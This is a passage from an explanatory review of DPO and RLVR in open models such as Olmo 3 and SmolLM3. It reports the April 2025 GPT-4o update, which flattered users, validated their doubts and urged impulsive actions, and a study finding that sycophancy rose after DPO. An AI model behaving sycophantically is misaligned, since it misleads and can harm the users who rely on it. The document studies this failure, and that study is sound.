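Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, list problems they had not anticipated from the original delta learning research. Models introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Some did better on hallucination tests but seemed to hallucinate more in conversation, which Geng and Lambert attribute to a bias towards length. They also found that one SFT checkpoint could score lower than another before DPO but much higher after it, so a team that runs DPO only on its best-scoring SFT model may not get the best final model.

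SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 Think trained on similar preference data, but their IFEval scores moved in opposite directions. According to jianyuh's notes, preference training raised SmolLM3's score by 15 to 20 points. The DPO stage lowered Olmo 3 Think's score by two to three points. SmolLM3 also trained on Tülu 3's preference pairs, many of which contain exact instructions, and this may explain the difference. Hugging Face chose APO for SmolLM3 because it did better than DPO in internal tests, but the announcement gives no figures. In the comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, the version of APO that SmolLM3 used did worse than DPO on all three models.

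SmolLM3 also got worse at handling long documents. Hugging Face traced most of this to an earlier stage of training on reasoning, but the preference data, limited to 24,000 tokens per example, may have contributed. The team fixed the problem by averaging the weights of the preference-trained model (90%) with those of an earlier checkpoint (10%).

### DPO beside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

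Tülu 3 introduced RLVR as a stage after DPO. RLVR keeps the RLHF objective but gives a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Olmo 3 follows the same order. The next table gives scores after each stage for the 32B models, including the longer reinforcement learning runs released as version 3.1. AIME is a mathematics competition.

| Model and benchmark | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
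| Instruct, AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| Instruct, IFEval | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Think, AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 78.1 |
| Think, IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 93.8 |
| Think, AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 |

DPO's largest gain was in chat for both models, but RLVR then undid part of that gain for Instruct and all of it for Think. DPO's more lasting benefit may be that it prepares a model for RLVR. In a test on the 7B Think model, RLVR raised the average score from 70.1 to 71.9 when it started from the SFT checkpoint, and from 72.7 to 74.1 when it started from the DPO checkpoint. These are single runs, but the DPO model also solved more AIME problems than the SFT model when allowed many attempts, which gives RLVR more correct answers to reinforce.

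DPO also takes much less compute than reinforcement learning. Tülu 3's 8B model needed 10 hours of DPO on eight processors. The first reinforcement learning run for Olmo 3 Think 7B took about 15 days on a much larger cluster, and a later repeat with faster software took 6 days.

Other recent open models combine the two. Lambert's examples include Liquid AI's LFM2, which used length-normalised DPO on partly refreshed responses before RLVR, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, which mixed DPO with a second offline loss. The LLM-jp-4 team was still building preference pairs in 2026.

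The newest recipes put more weight on other methods. In *Q&A 3*, Lambert describes an emerging pattern in which a team trains several specialist models in parallel, then merges their skills into one student model by on-policy distillation. The student generates responses, and the specialists guide it token by token. MiMo-V2-Flash follows this pattern. Nemotron-Cascade 2 combines this kind of distillation with reinforcement learning in stages, one domain at a time.

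Many teams drop the KL penalty in RLVR because they consider a program that checks answers harder to exploit than a learned reward model. The Olmo 3 team removed the penalty and saw no instability, although DeepSeek-R1 was trained with it. Training on verifiable rewards can still make a model worse in other areas. When the Olmo 3 team trained only on exact instructions, higher IFEval scores came with lower AlpacaEval scores, and mixing in other tasks prevented this.

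Lambert thinks DPO produces a solid model but not the best one. He thinks it suits recipes like Olmo's, which train on the outputs of many teacher models, and that it may help less where the earlier training is cleaner.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of a preference signal in a deployed model involved reinforcement learning rather than DPO. OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version was sycophantic, not only flattering users but also validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The problem was clear by April 27, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm. The next day it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

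OpenAI trains model updates with a weighted mix of reward signals. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal takes 1 point off a flattering answer, while user ratings add 3. If the ratings have a weight of 20%, flattery lowers the combined score by 0.2 points (0.8 − 0.6). At 30%, it raises the score by 0.2 points (0.9 − 0.7). This modest change in weight makes training encourage flattery instead of discouraging it, and testing each signal separately would not reveal the weight at which that happens.

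OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none that it used for deployment decisions measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. The tests' metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they partly measured the same approval that the new reward had trained the model to win. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update based on the A/B tests and later called this the wrong decision.

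OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes a passage in which OpenAI admits to focusing "too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before deployment and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good.

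OpenAI had extensive evaluations and live user tests but failed to predict the overall effect of a signal it had good reason to think useful. It is unclear how much of the effect came from the ratings. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and its accounts include no runs that remove the changes one at a time.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the open model Olmo 3 7B gave in to users at each stage of training. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through RLVR. Training only on the Qwen pairs led to more sycophancy than training only on the GPT-judged pairs. Sycophancy could increase even when the data was not about agreeing with users. The Olmo 3 team's main results include no test of sycophancy, so the recipe's benchmark gains did not reveal the increase.

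### Gaps in the published record

A published recipe is weak evidence about any one of its components. Between Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, the base model, the SFT data, the source of the preference pairs and the reinforcement learning all changed, so nobody can attribute the difference in quality to the preference stage. The small experiments in the reports are more informative, but teams run them to make quick decisions, and often run each setting only once and put more effort into the option they already favour.

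Teams mostly keep failed runs private. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* criticizes polished reports for leaving out mishaps, and describes a bug that deleted every system message from its own team's training data. The bug did not show up in the benchmark scores, and the team found it only by talking to the model. The playbook also says its team almost never runs post-training tests on a different base model, because behaviour depends too much on the model. If that is right, another team's published settings are at best a starting point for a search.

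The leading laboratories disclose far less. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI does not identify the main reward signal, the weight of each signal or the algorithm that optimised them. Lambert notes that the report on Kimi K3, a recent open-weight model, contains no mention of a KL penalty in its reinforcement learning objective, so readers can only guess that the team dropped it. He hypothesises that DPO has a low profile at the frontier because large laboratories have the engineers to run methods that can achieve better results.
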